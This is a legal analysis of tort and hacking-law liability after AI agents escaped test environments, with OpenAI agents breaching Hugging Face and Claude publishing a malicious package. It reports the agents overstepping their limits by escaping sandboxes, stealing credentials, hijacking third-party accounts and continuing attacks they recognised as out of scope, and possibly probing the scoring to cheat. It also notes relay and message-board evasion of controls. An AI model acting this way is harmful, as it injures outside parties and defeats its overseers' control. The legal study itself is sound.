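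**The decision to resume** is probably the claimant's best evidence. OpenAI took precautions on 5 and 6 July. It took the service offline on the day staff discovered the takeover, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had used and told the software's maker. But it reconnected a rebuilt version of the same service, and agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours after that version came online. A claimant would argue that fixing one flaw gives little protection against models that find new ones, especially in a test of how well they exploit flaws. OpenAI has since written that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust".

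On 27 June, responders linked suspicious network activity to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the package service to pass messages and move through the network. Stopping the run would have wasted some computing time and caused a delay. Another team had already seen forbidden internet access in May, which weakens a defense OpenAI could raise, that the activity the responders saw was internal and gave no sign of danger to outsiders.

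**Monitoring.** OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before July, it used such monitoring mainly on internal coding work. Because the company already had the tool, the cost of extending it was probably moderate, though not trivial for tens of thousands of agents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A jury could find that admission persuasive, because it suggests that people inside the company had identified the precaution.

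More monitoring alone would not have been enough, because the test continued even though the June alert worked. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A claimant would probably have to show that a careful company would have had a similar rule in July.

The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have removed them with little effort. However, an unsolved task may still be solvable, and a developer needs hard tasks to measure a strong model. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had calculated these figures before the attack.

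In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran the benchmark with the instructions and software from its commercial coding product. The models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than one per cent of its earlier level. If that result holds up, OpenAI could have greatly reduced the danger by changing the instructions. It might object that this would also make the models less willing to hack their assigned targets, which would spoil the measurement. But telling the models which systems are off limits should distort the test less than telling them to avoid hacking in general.

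IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state argues more broadly that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. In a negligence case, neither side should win on such a general comparison. OpenAI cannot rely on the value of testing if it could have run the same test more safely. But a claimant who multiplies an enormous hypothetical loss by some probability still has to name a precaution that would have reduced that expected loss.

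### Industry practice

Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that "what OpenAI was doing here was totally normal" (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). That would help OpenAI, because juries may treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care.

The developer could be negligent even if it followed industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that their crews could have avoided if they had heard the weather forecasts by radio. Few tug owners supplied radio receivers at the time. Judge Hand held the owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

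Saxe's other comments help a claimant too. He thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, leaving no network connection between the test machines and the outside world, though he acknowledged that he did not know the details of the set-up. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, was surprised that the company had not already been monitoring whole sequences of actions and said that this should be standard. Alan Woodward, the Surrey professor who had criticised Irregular, called it "probably slightly reckless" to let the agent get so far. All three were commenting on OpenAI's early disclosures. An expert witness who had read the dates in the technical report might be harsher, or might give the company some credit for its repairs on 5 July.

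There is still no agreed standard to compare OpenAI with. In *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), experts at the security research firm IANS noted that the industry had yet to decide which controls it should adopt. A claimant would therefore rely more on what OpenAI knew than on any rule it broke.

A jury might never hear some of this evidence. The lawsuits are in a state court, where California Evidence Code section 1151 restricts evidence of later precautions much as federal Rule 407 does. A claimant could argue that OpenAI's statement about the missed day of warning is an analysis of the accident rather than a precaution. OpenAI would answer that the statement is about its new monitoring. The events of May, June and early July do not raise this problem, because they came before the attack.

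### "Entirely foreseeable" or "unprecedented"?

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI announced it as an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)), and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also called it unprecedented (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The attack can be both unprecedented and foreseeable, because legal foreseeability requires only that a careful defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm.

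In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1983), a car left a busy Los Angeles road and hit a phone booth. The man inside said the door had jammed when he tried to escape. The California Supreme Court let his claim against the companies responsible for the booth go to a jury. A jury could find that they should have foreseen a car hitting a booth so close to the road, even if they could not have foreseen that particular driver. An earlier car had hit a booth in the same place.

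A claimant needs to show only that OpenAI should have expected a model under test to get onto the internet and interfere with someone else's computers, not that it should have foreseen hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board and attacking a company together, which hardly anyone would have predicted. Agents had already interfered with an outside platform in a similar way on 26 May. While working on unrelated tasks through an approved internet service, some of them found six Hugging Face users' credentials that had leaked online, and used them to create a repository on the platform and set up a relay for further traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the July attack, but both involved Hugging Face and a similar disregard for permission.

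How much of this OpenAI knew at the time is less clear. Its report does not establish that anyone had noticed the leaked credentials in May. The company also wrote that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. This is a weak excuse, because responders had identified an improvised message board on 27 June, and California Civil Code section 2332 treats an employer as knowing what its employees know and ought to have passed on.

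A company can also be negligent for failing to look for warning signs. When OpenAI later reviewed its training records, it found that during one of the training runs that produced the main model involved, the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for ways around a task and had sometimes been rewarded for it. OpenAI could argue that it found this pattern only with methods and hindsight it lacked before the attack. That argument would probably need expert evidence on what a review in June could have found.

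The rest of the evidence is more general. The state notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Decoder reported shortly after OpenAI's disclosure that METR had documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, but a claimant would have to show that OpenAI could have known of them before 11 July. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) sets the state's claim beside OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot", but that description proves little about what OpenAI should have known beforehand. "Entirely foreseeable" is a reasonable description of the danger by 7 July, but it is too strong for early May, when OpenAI had seen much less.

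### Did the models or the software flaw break the chain?

The claimant also has to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused the harm. If OpenAI had kept the tests off after 5 July, the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not have been running on 11 July. OpenAI could reply that a short pause would only have delayed the attack, because the agents escaped in July through a different flaw from the one it had just blocked. The claimant would therefore need to show what a careful company would have done during the pause, which might include disconnecting the package service and supplying software in advance. OpenAI later removed the service from that environment altogether, but section 1151 would limit the use of that evidence.

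OpenAI might then argue that the models' own choices caused the harm. METR found that agents joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. If the agents had been human contractors, OpenAI could call their deliberate wrongdoing a superseding cause, an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. AB 316 probably blocks this argument in California.

The argument would be difficult to make even without the statute. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing the driver. The station blamed the teenagers, but the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station because its contest had made reckless driving foreseeable.

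The comparison with a benchmark is fairly close. OpenAI gave its agents a score to pursue, and they pursued it by dangerous means. OpenAI and METR disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but both explanations connect the attack to the test. OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it.

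An unknown software flaw is even less likely to count as a superseding cause, because it already existed when OpenAI connected the service and so did not intervene between the company's decision and the harm. It still matters to breach that the flaw was unknown, since nobody can repair a flaw they have not found. But the reason to have a second barrier is that such flaws are possible. If the vendor was also careless, that may change how the companies divide the loss, but it does not by itself release OpenAI.

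### The economic loss rule

Hugging Face could prove all of this and still lose if a court decides that its loss is purely economic.

The leading California authority is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Gas escaped for almost four months from a storage facility near Los Angeles, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company, but they did not claim personal injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court unanimously held that the company owed them no duty of care to prevent purely economic loss, even though the loss was foreseeable.

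The court was worried about where liability would stop. The plaintiffs wanted to represent every business within five miles, but a shop slightly farther away might have lost just as much, and so might its suppliers. The court recognised an exception where the parties have a "special relationship", as in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979). In that case, a restaurant could sue a contractor for profits it lost because the contractor was slow to finish work on its rented premises. The restaurant's landlord had hired the contractor, and both had intended the work to benefit the restaurant. OpenAI did not run its test for Hugging Face's benefit, so this exception is unlikely to apply.

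Hugging Face's better argument is that the rule does not cover its loss. The agents ran commands on 41 of its own servers, took over at least one machine completely and downloaded four private code repositories, so it was not a bystander that lost trade because someone else's computers had failed. A court could allow Hugging Face to sue without allowing every business that lost trade to do so, by limiting recovery to organisations whose systems the agents entered.

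The rule makes an exception for financial loss that follows from physical damage to property, but it is uncertain whether a digital intrusion causes such damage.

Taking control of a server interferes with its owner's rights, but the server may still work well afterwards. *Intel v. Hamidi*, the case about unwanted emails, concerned a different tort, but it suggests that unauthorised use alone would not count as damage. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune (2026)), which would help OpenAI on this point.

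Hugging Face still has the code and datasets that were copied from it, so the copying did not destroy anything. It could have reduced their value, since a secret is worth less once someone else has it, and agents moved some private data to public parts of the platform. In *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003), a federal appeals court applying California law treated an internet domain name as property that someone could wrongfully take, but the owner had lost the domain altogether. A court that accepts data as property could still conclude that copying it is not physical damage.

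Hugging Face had to replace credentials, and a company in its position might also rebuild servers that it no longer trusted. It could argue that the servers were physically damaged. Courts have accepted that asbestos dust can physically damage a building that is structurally sound but unusable until someone cleans it. The agents also left their own programs on the servers, which would need to be removed as the dust would.

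OpenAI would cite *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), where an operator's mistake wiped out a company's database. A California appeals court held that the cost of restoring the data was not a "direct physical loss", because nothing tangible had been lost or damaged. The court was interpreting an insurance policy, not deciding what negligence law protects, so a court hearing a negligence claim could decline to follow the ruling. I think the clean-up is Hugging Face's best claim to property damage, but a court could easily reject it.

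In *Hamidi*, the court refused to treat the hours that Intel's employees spent reading and blocking emails as damage to its computers. Courts have sometimes been more willing to count an individual's lost time. In *Bass v. Facebook* (2019), a federal court in California allowed a negligence claim over a data breach to proceed, partly because the user had lost his own time and not just money. For a company, lost working time mostly means wages, which look like ordinary economic loss.

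People outside Hugging Face are in different positions. The agents downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account and took control of another company's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. Both victims could argue that the agents interfered directly with something that belonged to them, though they would face the same dispute about physical damage. A start-up that lost a contract because it stopped using Hugging Face during the clean-up would be much closer to the businesses near the gas leak, and would almost certainly lose.

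Hugging Face might also have a claim in contract. OpenAI was one of its customers, and on 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. If the terms of service prohibited unauthorised access by a customer's systems, the economic loss rule would not stop Hugging Face from suing for breach. But the terms might also limit how much it could recover.

Ramakrishnan's proposal to extend the duty of care to purely economic loss would remove most of these problems, but no California court has adopted it for AI. Until one does, a victim that has lost only data, working time or business may do better under a hacking statute. The federal and California statutes both recognise some costs of investigating an intrusion, though the victim would have to prove that the defendant had the state of mind they require.

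## Software vendors, hosting services and hacked companies in the same chain of events

OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through another company's software and accounts on several online services. Claude's malicious package reached its victims through a public registry. A victim could sue the companies behind these products and services as well as the lab, and a lab that has paid compensation could ask them to contribute. *AI Running Wild* (Romano, 2026) names infrastructure providers and security vendors among the parties that courts may examine. Most of these companies have good defences, because they knew much less about the danger than the labs did.

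### The vendor of the flawed software

The agents broke through Artifactory, a package service made by the software company JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own machines. To win a negligence claim against JFrog, Hugging Face would have to show that JFrog failed to design or test Artifactory with reasonable care, and that this failure let the agents out. A flaw that nobody knew about does not prove carelessness, since all large programs contain such flaws. But JFrog's ignorance of the flaw is not a complete defence, because ordinary testing might have revealed it.

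To show causation, Hugging Face would need expert evidence about the particular flaw that the agents used from 8 July to get out. The June takeover involved a separate flaw. According to OpenAI, an agent sent Artifactory a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and Artifactory returned a valid one. An expert might well say that a competent vendor would have tested for this, but the agents did not get out that way. They found other flaws too, but one played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they used another only after most of the theft was over.

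JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) states that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. If that period began on 5 July, the patched system still contained the flaw that the agents used on 8 July. A better argument for JFrog is that OpenAI reported a flaw to it on 6 July, almost six weeks after agents had first reached the internet through Artifactory. Another is that OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential, which the agents used to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw.

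JFrog could add that OpenAI chose to put Artifactory between hacking models and the internet. A vendor may be liable when a defect in its product lets harm through, but it has a much better defence if the customer used the product for a job it wasn't designed to do. Artifactory is mainly for managing software packages, though OpenAI was also using it for a foreseeable purpose, to avoid connecting machines directly to public registries. JFrog's strongest point may be that OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, after discovering the takeover. A court could treat that decision as a superseding cause more easily than anything the agents did, because the people who made it knew of the danger.

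Product liability fits JFrog better than a lab because JFrog sells Artifactory, but courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms, but remarked that software that fails to do what it was designed for might be one. Even if a court treated Artifactory as a product, strict product liability generally excludes purely financial loss, so Hugging Face would face the same argument about physical damage as in its case against OpenAI.

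Software licences commonly disclaim warranties and cap what the vendor owes, often at the fees the customer has paid. Such terms would not bind Hugging Face, but they could greatly reduce what OpenAI recovers if it pays Hugging Face and then seeks reimbursement from JFrog. California Civil Code section 1668 stops a company from contracting out of liability for fraud or wilful injury, but nothing suggests that JFrog committed either. Large customers often negotiate their own terms, so OpenAI's may differ from JFrog's standard licence.

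### Delta v. CrowdStrike and the MOVEit cases

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She also let Delta pursue a claim for computer trespass.

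Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* treats the same ruling as largely a defeat for Delta, because the judge dismissed its product liability and deceptive practices claims and the contract may cap any damages. It notes that a Georgia judge can dismiss a complaint only if no claim could possibly succeed. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of who will win. The case was still pending in January 2026, when Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage* reported on it.

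Delta has two advantages against CrowdStrike that Hugging Face would lack against JFrog. First, it alleges a specific omission, that CrowdStrike released the update without minimal testing and without sending it to a few machines first (CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*). JFrog's software, by contrast, did damage only after someone attacked it. Second, Delta was a customer. CrowdStrike says the negligence claim survived because Delta alleged a confidential relationship between the companies, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*. Hugging Face could hardly allege one with JFrog.

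Delta's passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, sued it in Texas and lost. According to CrowdStrike (2025), the judge held that the federal Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed without giving reasons. This defense is specific to airlines, so it would not protect a vendor sued by a hacked AI company.

The litigation over MOVEit, a file-transfer product made by Progress Software, is a closer comparison. In 2023 criminals exploited a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit and stole personal data that many organisations had sent through it. In July 2025 a federal judge let negligence and contract claims proceed but dismissed some statutory ones (MLex's *US judge lets negligence, contract claims advance in MOVEit data breach case* (2025)). Cohen Milstein, a law firm for the claimants, reports that the negligence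 claims against Progress itself survived. *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), by Hagens Berman, another claimants' firm, reports that the judge also found it plausible that organisations using MOVEit directly had failed to protect the data.

A court may let strangers sue both the vendor and the customer over a flaw that neither knew about. But the MOVEit rulings only tested whether the complaints were adequate. The claimants' data had also passed through MOVEit, whereas Hugging Face had no data in OpenAI's copy of Artifactory. Progress could expect flaws in MOVEit to expose the people whose files it carried, but JFrog would have had to foresee harm to a company whose only connection with Artifactory was that an AI model used it to reach that company.

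A vendor's customers can sue it for breach of contract. *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery* (Gross, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court revived two suits by insurers trying to recover their policyholders' ransomware losses from the software company Blackbaud. OpenAI could also sue JFrog in contract for its own clean-up costs, subject to the licence.

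### Relays, storage accounts and what the hosts knew

From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored stolen credentials and attack code in an account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had found the account's login details in a public archive of pasted text. They also launched attacks on Hugging Face from the application they had taken over on Modal, the cloud service. Based on OpenAI's disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts four compromised accounts on four services.

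A host has no general duty to protect strangers from the people who use its service. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that a defendant who did not create a danger must protect someone from it only if the defendant has a special relationship with that person or with whoever poses the danger. Nothing public shows that Modal or Organization 1 knew about the agents at the time. OpenAI found no harm to Organization 1's own systems, and Modal says its platform and isolation were not compromised. A host that received a specific warning and left the account running would have a weaker defense.

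A host does not become an accomplice just by providing a service to a wrongdoer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack by letting the group use their platforms. The claimants needed to show that the companies had consciously and culpably taken part, and offering the same service to everyone was not enough.

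Cloud companies owe more to people whose data they store. In October 2025, a federal judge in Montana let students and parents continue their negligence claims against Snowflake, a cloud data company, after criminals stole school records (Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025)). Hugging Face was not storing its data with Modal or Organization 1, so the case does not help Hugging Face against either of them.

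The customers who left the accounts open are easier to blame. The application on Modal accepted requests without authentication, and the owner of the storage account had let a password become public. California courts have decided similar cases about stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a motorist who had left her key in the ignition was not liable for a thief's careless driving. In *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners* (1984), the court let a claim go to trial because the defendant had left a truck unlocked overnight, with the key inside, in an area where theft was likely. An open application that runs whatever code it receives is arguably more like the truck in *Palma*, while a leaked password to an ordinary storage account is more like the car in *Richards*.

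### Section 230 and the package registry

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Under *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court's test, a defendant has immunity from a state-law claim if three things are true:

- it provides or uses an interactive computer service
- the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker
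- another person or entity provided the information

PyPI, the Python registry where Claude published its package, meets the first condition. A claim that it should have screened or removed the package probably meets the second. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on section 230 when it upheld the dismissal of a negligence claim over a fraudulent cryptocurrency app in Apple's App Store. A malicious package in a registry is very similar to such an app.

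The third condition is unusual here because an AI model wrote the package. The statute defines an information content provider as a person or entity responsible, even partly, for creating the information. Claude is neither a person nor an entity, but Anthropic is an entity and ran the model that wrote the code. A court would probably treat Anthropic as the package's provider rather than hold that it had none. For the same reason, Anthropic could not claim the immunity itself.

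PyPI would have a good defence even without section 230. Its security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour. A claimant could argue that PyPI should have checked the identity of new uploaders, since Claude had registered with a free email address. But identity checks would burden every volunteer who publishes software there, and might not stop a model that keeps looking for a way around them.

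The immunity protects hosts less when the complaint is about their own engineering. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents could sue over a speed display in Snapchat that had allegedly encouraged their sons to drive dangerously, because the claim concerned the app's design rather than anything a user had posted. If a flaw in Modal's isolation had let the agents into another customer's machine, that customer's claim would also concern design. A complaint that a host should have blocked relayed traffic is harder to classify.

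### The hacked company's own fault

A defendant can argue that the victim's poor security contributed to the loss. California adopted pure comparative negligence in *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), so a victim's carelessness reduces its compensation in proportion to its share of the fault but never eliminates it. Other states are stricter with careless victims. The table uses an invented loss of $2 million.

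| Rule | Victim 20% at fault | Victim 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault (California) | $1.6 million | $800,000 |
| Modified comparative fault (most states) | $1.6 million | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence (a few, including Virginia and Maryland) | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI could point to weaknesses in Hugging Face's security. The agents got in through two flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, both of which let a dataset's author run code on its servers (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). The agents also found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset on the site. Users had exposed them, so Hugging Face was not directly at fault, but OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face should have searched its site for live credentials. Anthropic has simpler arguments against its models' victims, which had weak passwords and, in one case, a debugging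 page that displayed credentials to anyone who visited.

Late detection matters only for losses that faster action would have prevented. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 on Saturday 11 July and downloaded its source code at 00:50 on Monday, nearly 33 hours later. A response on Saturday could have prevented the download. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates about 5,000 of the attack's 17,600 recorded actions to 12 and 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. California's restriction on evidence of later precautions is not limited to precautions taken by defendants, so it would probably stop OpenAI from using that change to prove Hugging Face was careless.

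A jury may not be very receptive to the argument that the hacked companies were partly to blame. Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Two of the organisations that Claude hacked had noticed nothing, but Anthropic hadn't either until its July review. CrowdStrike makes a comparable argument against Delta, blaming the length of the disruption on Delta's old computer systems and its refusal of offers of help. Even if that is true, it would explain only the later cancellations.

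It also matters whether the law treats the intrusion as deliberate. Carelessness by the victim is traditionally no defence to an intentional tort, so a burglar owes no less because the householder left a window open. The agents broke in on purpose, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but comparative fault depends on what the defendant did wrong. If OpenAI is liable for running a careless test, Hugging Face's carelessness counts against its claim. If a court found that OpenAI had committed an intentional trespass, for example by attributing the agents' purpose to the company, OpenAI would probably lose the defence. A victim with weak security therefore has a reason to plead an intentional wrong, although it is harder to prove.

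### The owners of the 15 systems

Claude's package ran on 15 systems that Claude had not known existed. Their owners can sue Anthropic and Irregular in negligence if they can show a recoverable loss. Neither company had to foresee these particular owners, because anyone who publishes malicious code in a public registry puts whoever installs it at risk. The group is also small and easy to define, which addresses the usual concern about unlimited liability.

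Many of the owners may have suffered no loss. The package's name came from an invented company's instructions, so few people had a reason to install it, and some of the systems were automated scanners. When a scanner runs suspicious code on a disposable machine and then wipes the machine, its owner loses almost nothing.

The security company whose credentials Claude stole suffered real harm after its malware scanner ran the package. Anthropic could argue that a business that installs unknown packages to look for malware accepts the risk that some contain it. In *Priebe v. Nelson* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a kennel worker bitten by a dog in her care. The company would answer that it had accepted the risk of malware running on its scanner, not of someone using its credentials to attack the rest of its network. A court might still reduce the damages Anthropic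 owes for comparative fault, because a scanner built to run dangerous code should not hold credentials for other systems.

A hacked company's customers could in turn sue it if the intrusion exposed their data, as people sued organisations that used MOVEit. Hugging Face's risk of such claims looks small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmarks the agents were trying to solve.

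Some of the other owners may not know they have a claim. In July Anthropic said it had notified the security company and PyPI, but did not mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems. Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused such an incident may hold most of the evidence, and advises companies to record when and how each package entered their systems. An owner without those records would have to rely on Anthropic's transcripts or PyPI's download logs to prove that the package ran.

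## Computer hacking law and the question of intent, 1988 to August 2026

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to demonstrate how weak network security was and designed the worm to use little computing time. It checked whether each machine already held a copy and normally did not copy itself again if the machine reported one. Morris feared that other programmers would block the worm by setting their machines to report a copy falsely, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. This produced far too many copies, and machines at universities, military sites and medical research facilities crashed or froze. Dealing with the worm cost each site an estimated $200 to more than $53,000.

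A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute. The judge gave him three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he meant to cause harm. The Second Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that the word "intentionally" applied to getting into the computers, not to the resulting damage.

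In August 2026 Schneier compared the worm to the Hugging Face attack, calling both experiments that had escaped the lab, and asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the same act. Much of the Morris ruling carries over. The court held Morris responsible despite his motive and his surprise at the scale of the damage, even for machines he had not individually chosen. The worm got in through bugs in two programs and by guessing passwords, among other methods, and the AI agents of 2026 used similar means. The court treated the worm's entry as unauthorised access even though Morris had permission to use several computers on the network.

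Morris released the worm on purpose, from a computer at MIT so that nobody would trace it to Cornell, and he built it to enter machines on which he had no account. He intended the access but not the extent of the harm, whereas in the tests at OpenAI and Irregular the access appears to have been accidental. The Second Circuit noted that Congress had chosen the word "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Morris would have had a much better defence if he had been testing the worm on a network he believed was sealed, and it had got out because someone left a cable plugged in.

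### What the CFAA requires

Congress has rewritten the act several times since Morris's trial. The table shows the offences most relevant to AI tests. The wording of the three damage offences comes from govinfo, the US government's publishing site. These offences cover practically every computer connected to the internet.

| Provision | Unauthorised access | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Must be intentional, and the defendant must obtain information | Not required |
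| (a)(5)(A) | Not required, but the defendant must knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | Must be intentional |
| (a)(5)(B) | Must be intentional | Must be reckless |
| (a)(5)(C) | Must be intentional | Any damage, if there is also loss |

The act defines damage as impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Claude's deletion of a user account fits that definition. Copying a private code repository may not, but (a)(2) covers it anyway.

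A defendant can also dispute whether access was unauthorised. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization", as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Anthropic could cite this ruling to defend its model's reading of a debugging page that showed credentials to every visitor, but using those credentials to log in goes beyond collecting public data.

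Section 1030(g) lets a victim sue, but usually only for a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Physical injury and threats to public health or safety, among other harms, also qualify. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems, as well as revenue lost while a service is interrupted. The statute would therefore compensate Hugging Face for the kind of expense that the economic loss rule might exclude from a negligence claim. An owner who lost an afternoon wiping a scanner that had run Claude's malicious package would probably not reach $5,000.

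The same section bars civil actions for negligent design or manufacture of software. JFrog, whose package software OpenAI's agents exploited, could rely on that bar. A lab might also argue that a complaint about how it trained a model is really about design.

A victim who sues must prove that the defendant violated the act, so a civil claim requires the same intent as a prosecution, although the standard of proof is lower. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the US Supreme Court said that a statute with both criminal and civil uses must mean the same thing in both. A judge who read "intentionally" more broadly to help a hacked company would therefore also broaden the crime.

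### Written permission and the Coalfire arrests

Human penetration testers are paid to break into computers, and their work is lawful because the owners permit it. Before a test, the client normally signs a document that lists the systems in scope, the permitted methods and dates, and a contact in case the police arrive.

An authorisation letter protects testers only as far as the signatory's authority extends. Iowa's state court administration hired Coalfire, a security company, to test its defences, including those of several buildings. In September 2019, two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, entered the Dallas County courthouse at night, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed deputies their authorisation letter, but the sheriff arrested them because the courthouse belonged to the county, which had not agreed to the test. State officials then said they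 had not expected the test to include forced entry.

Prosecutors charged the two testers with burglary, reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped them in January 2020. In 2026 the county agreed to pay the men $600,000 to settle a lawsuit over the arrests. The testers' client at least used the building they entered, but Anthropic and Irregular had no connection with the real company that shared a name with their invented target, so no agreement between the two firms could authorise an attack on it.

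American courts have taken a similar view of online permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), users had let Power Ventures into their Facebook accounts, but a federal appeals court held that their permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) discusses how a judge later relied on that case against an AI shopping agent. A lab is in a weaker position than Power Ventures because it did not have even an account holder's permission.

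Missing permission alone does not make the lab guilty. The law professor Orin Kerr notes in the *NYU Law Review* that most unauthorised access statutes require the defendant to know about both the access and the lack of authorisation. A human tester who mistypes an address and breaks into a stranger's server, believing that it belongs to the client, knows only about the access. The mistake should be a good defence to a criminal charge, though probably not to a negligence claim. Irregular's staff, who believed that the tests were isolated, could make the same argument.

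The tester would lose that defence if they realised the mistake and carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after describing its target as a real company, but it is unclear whether that counts against anyone.

### Whose intent counts when no employee chose the target

Courts judge a company's intent by the intent of the people who work for it. Since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), companies have been criminally liable under federal law for what employees do within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. If a human at Irregular had recognised that the company was real and continued the test, Irregular would probably have been liable under this rule.

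No equivalent rule covers a model. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an artificial entity cannot have criminal intent, and calls the result a responsibility gap when an agent with a lawful objective commits a crime to achieve it. When someone uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime, such as a child sent to steal a purse, criminal law has long treated the planner as the thief, but only because the planner intended a theft. KQED points out that OpenAI staff told the models to hack but did not tell them to break into another company's servers.

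A claimant could instead combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury do this when a bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals. At OpenAI, staff noticed different warning signs between late May and 5 July, and together they arguably knew that the agents were dangerous to outsiders. Some courts have been wary of this method, and the appeals court in Washington, DC rejected it as a way to prove a guilty state of mind in a fraud case, *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010). Even where courts accept it, several employees' combined knowledge of a risk does not amount to an intention to enter someone else's computer.

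The Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) that a defendant is wilfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. OpenAI's failure to use some of the monitoring its own researchers considered important looks more like neglect than deliberate avoidance, unless internal messages show otherwise.

The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is probably the best evidence for a prosecutor. In many areas of law, someone who knows a result is practically certain counts as intending it, and OpenAI knew its agents had already got around one set of controls. But staff had made repairs before the restart, which suggests they expected the new controls to work. They may have been reckless to expect this, but a reckless mistake does not count as an intentional break-in.

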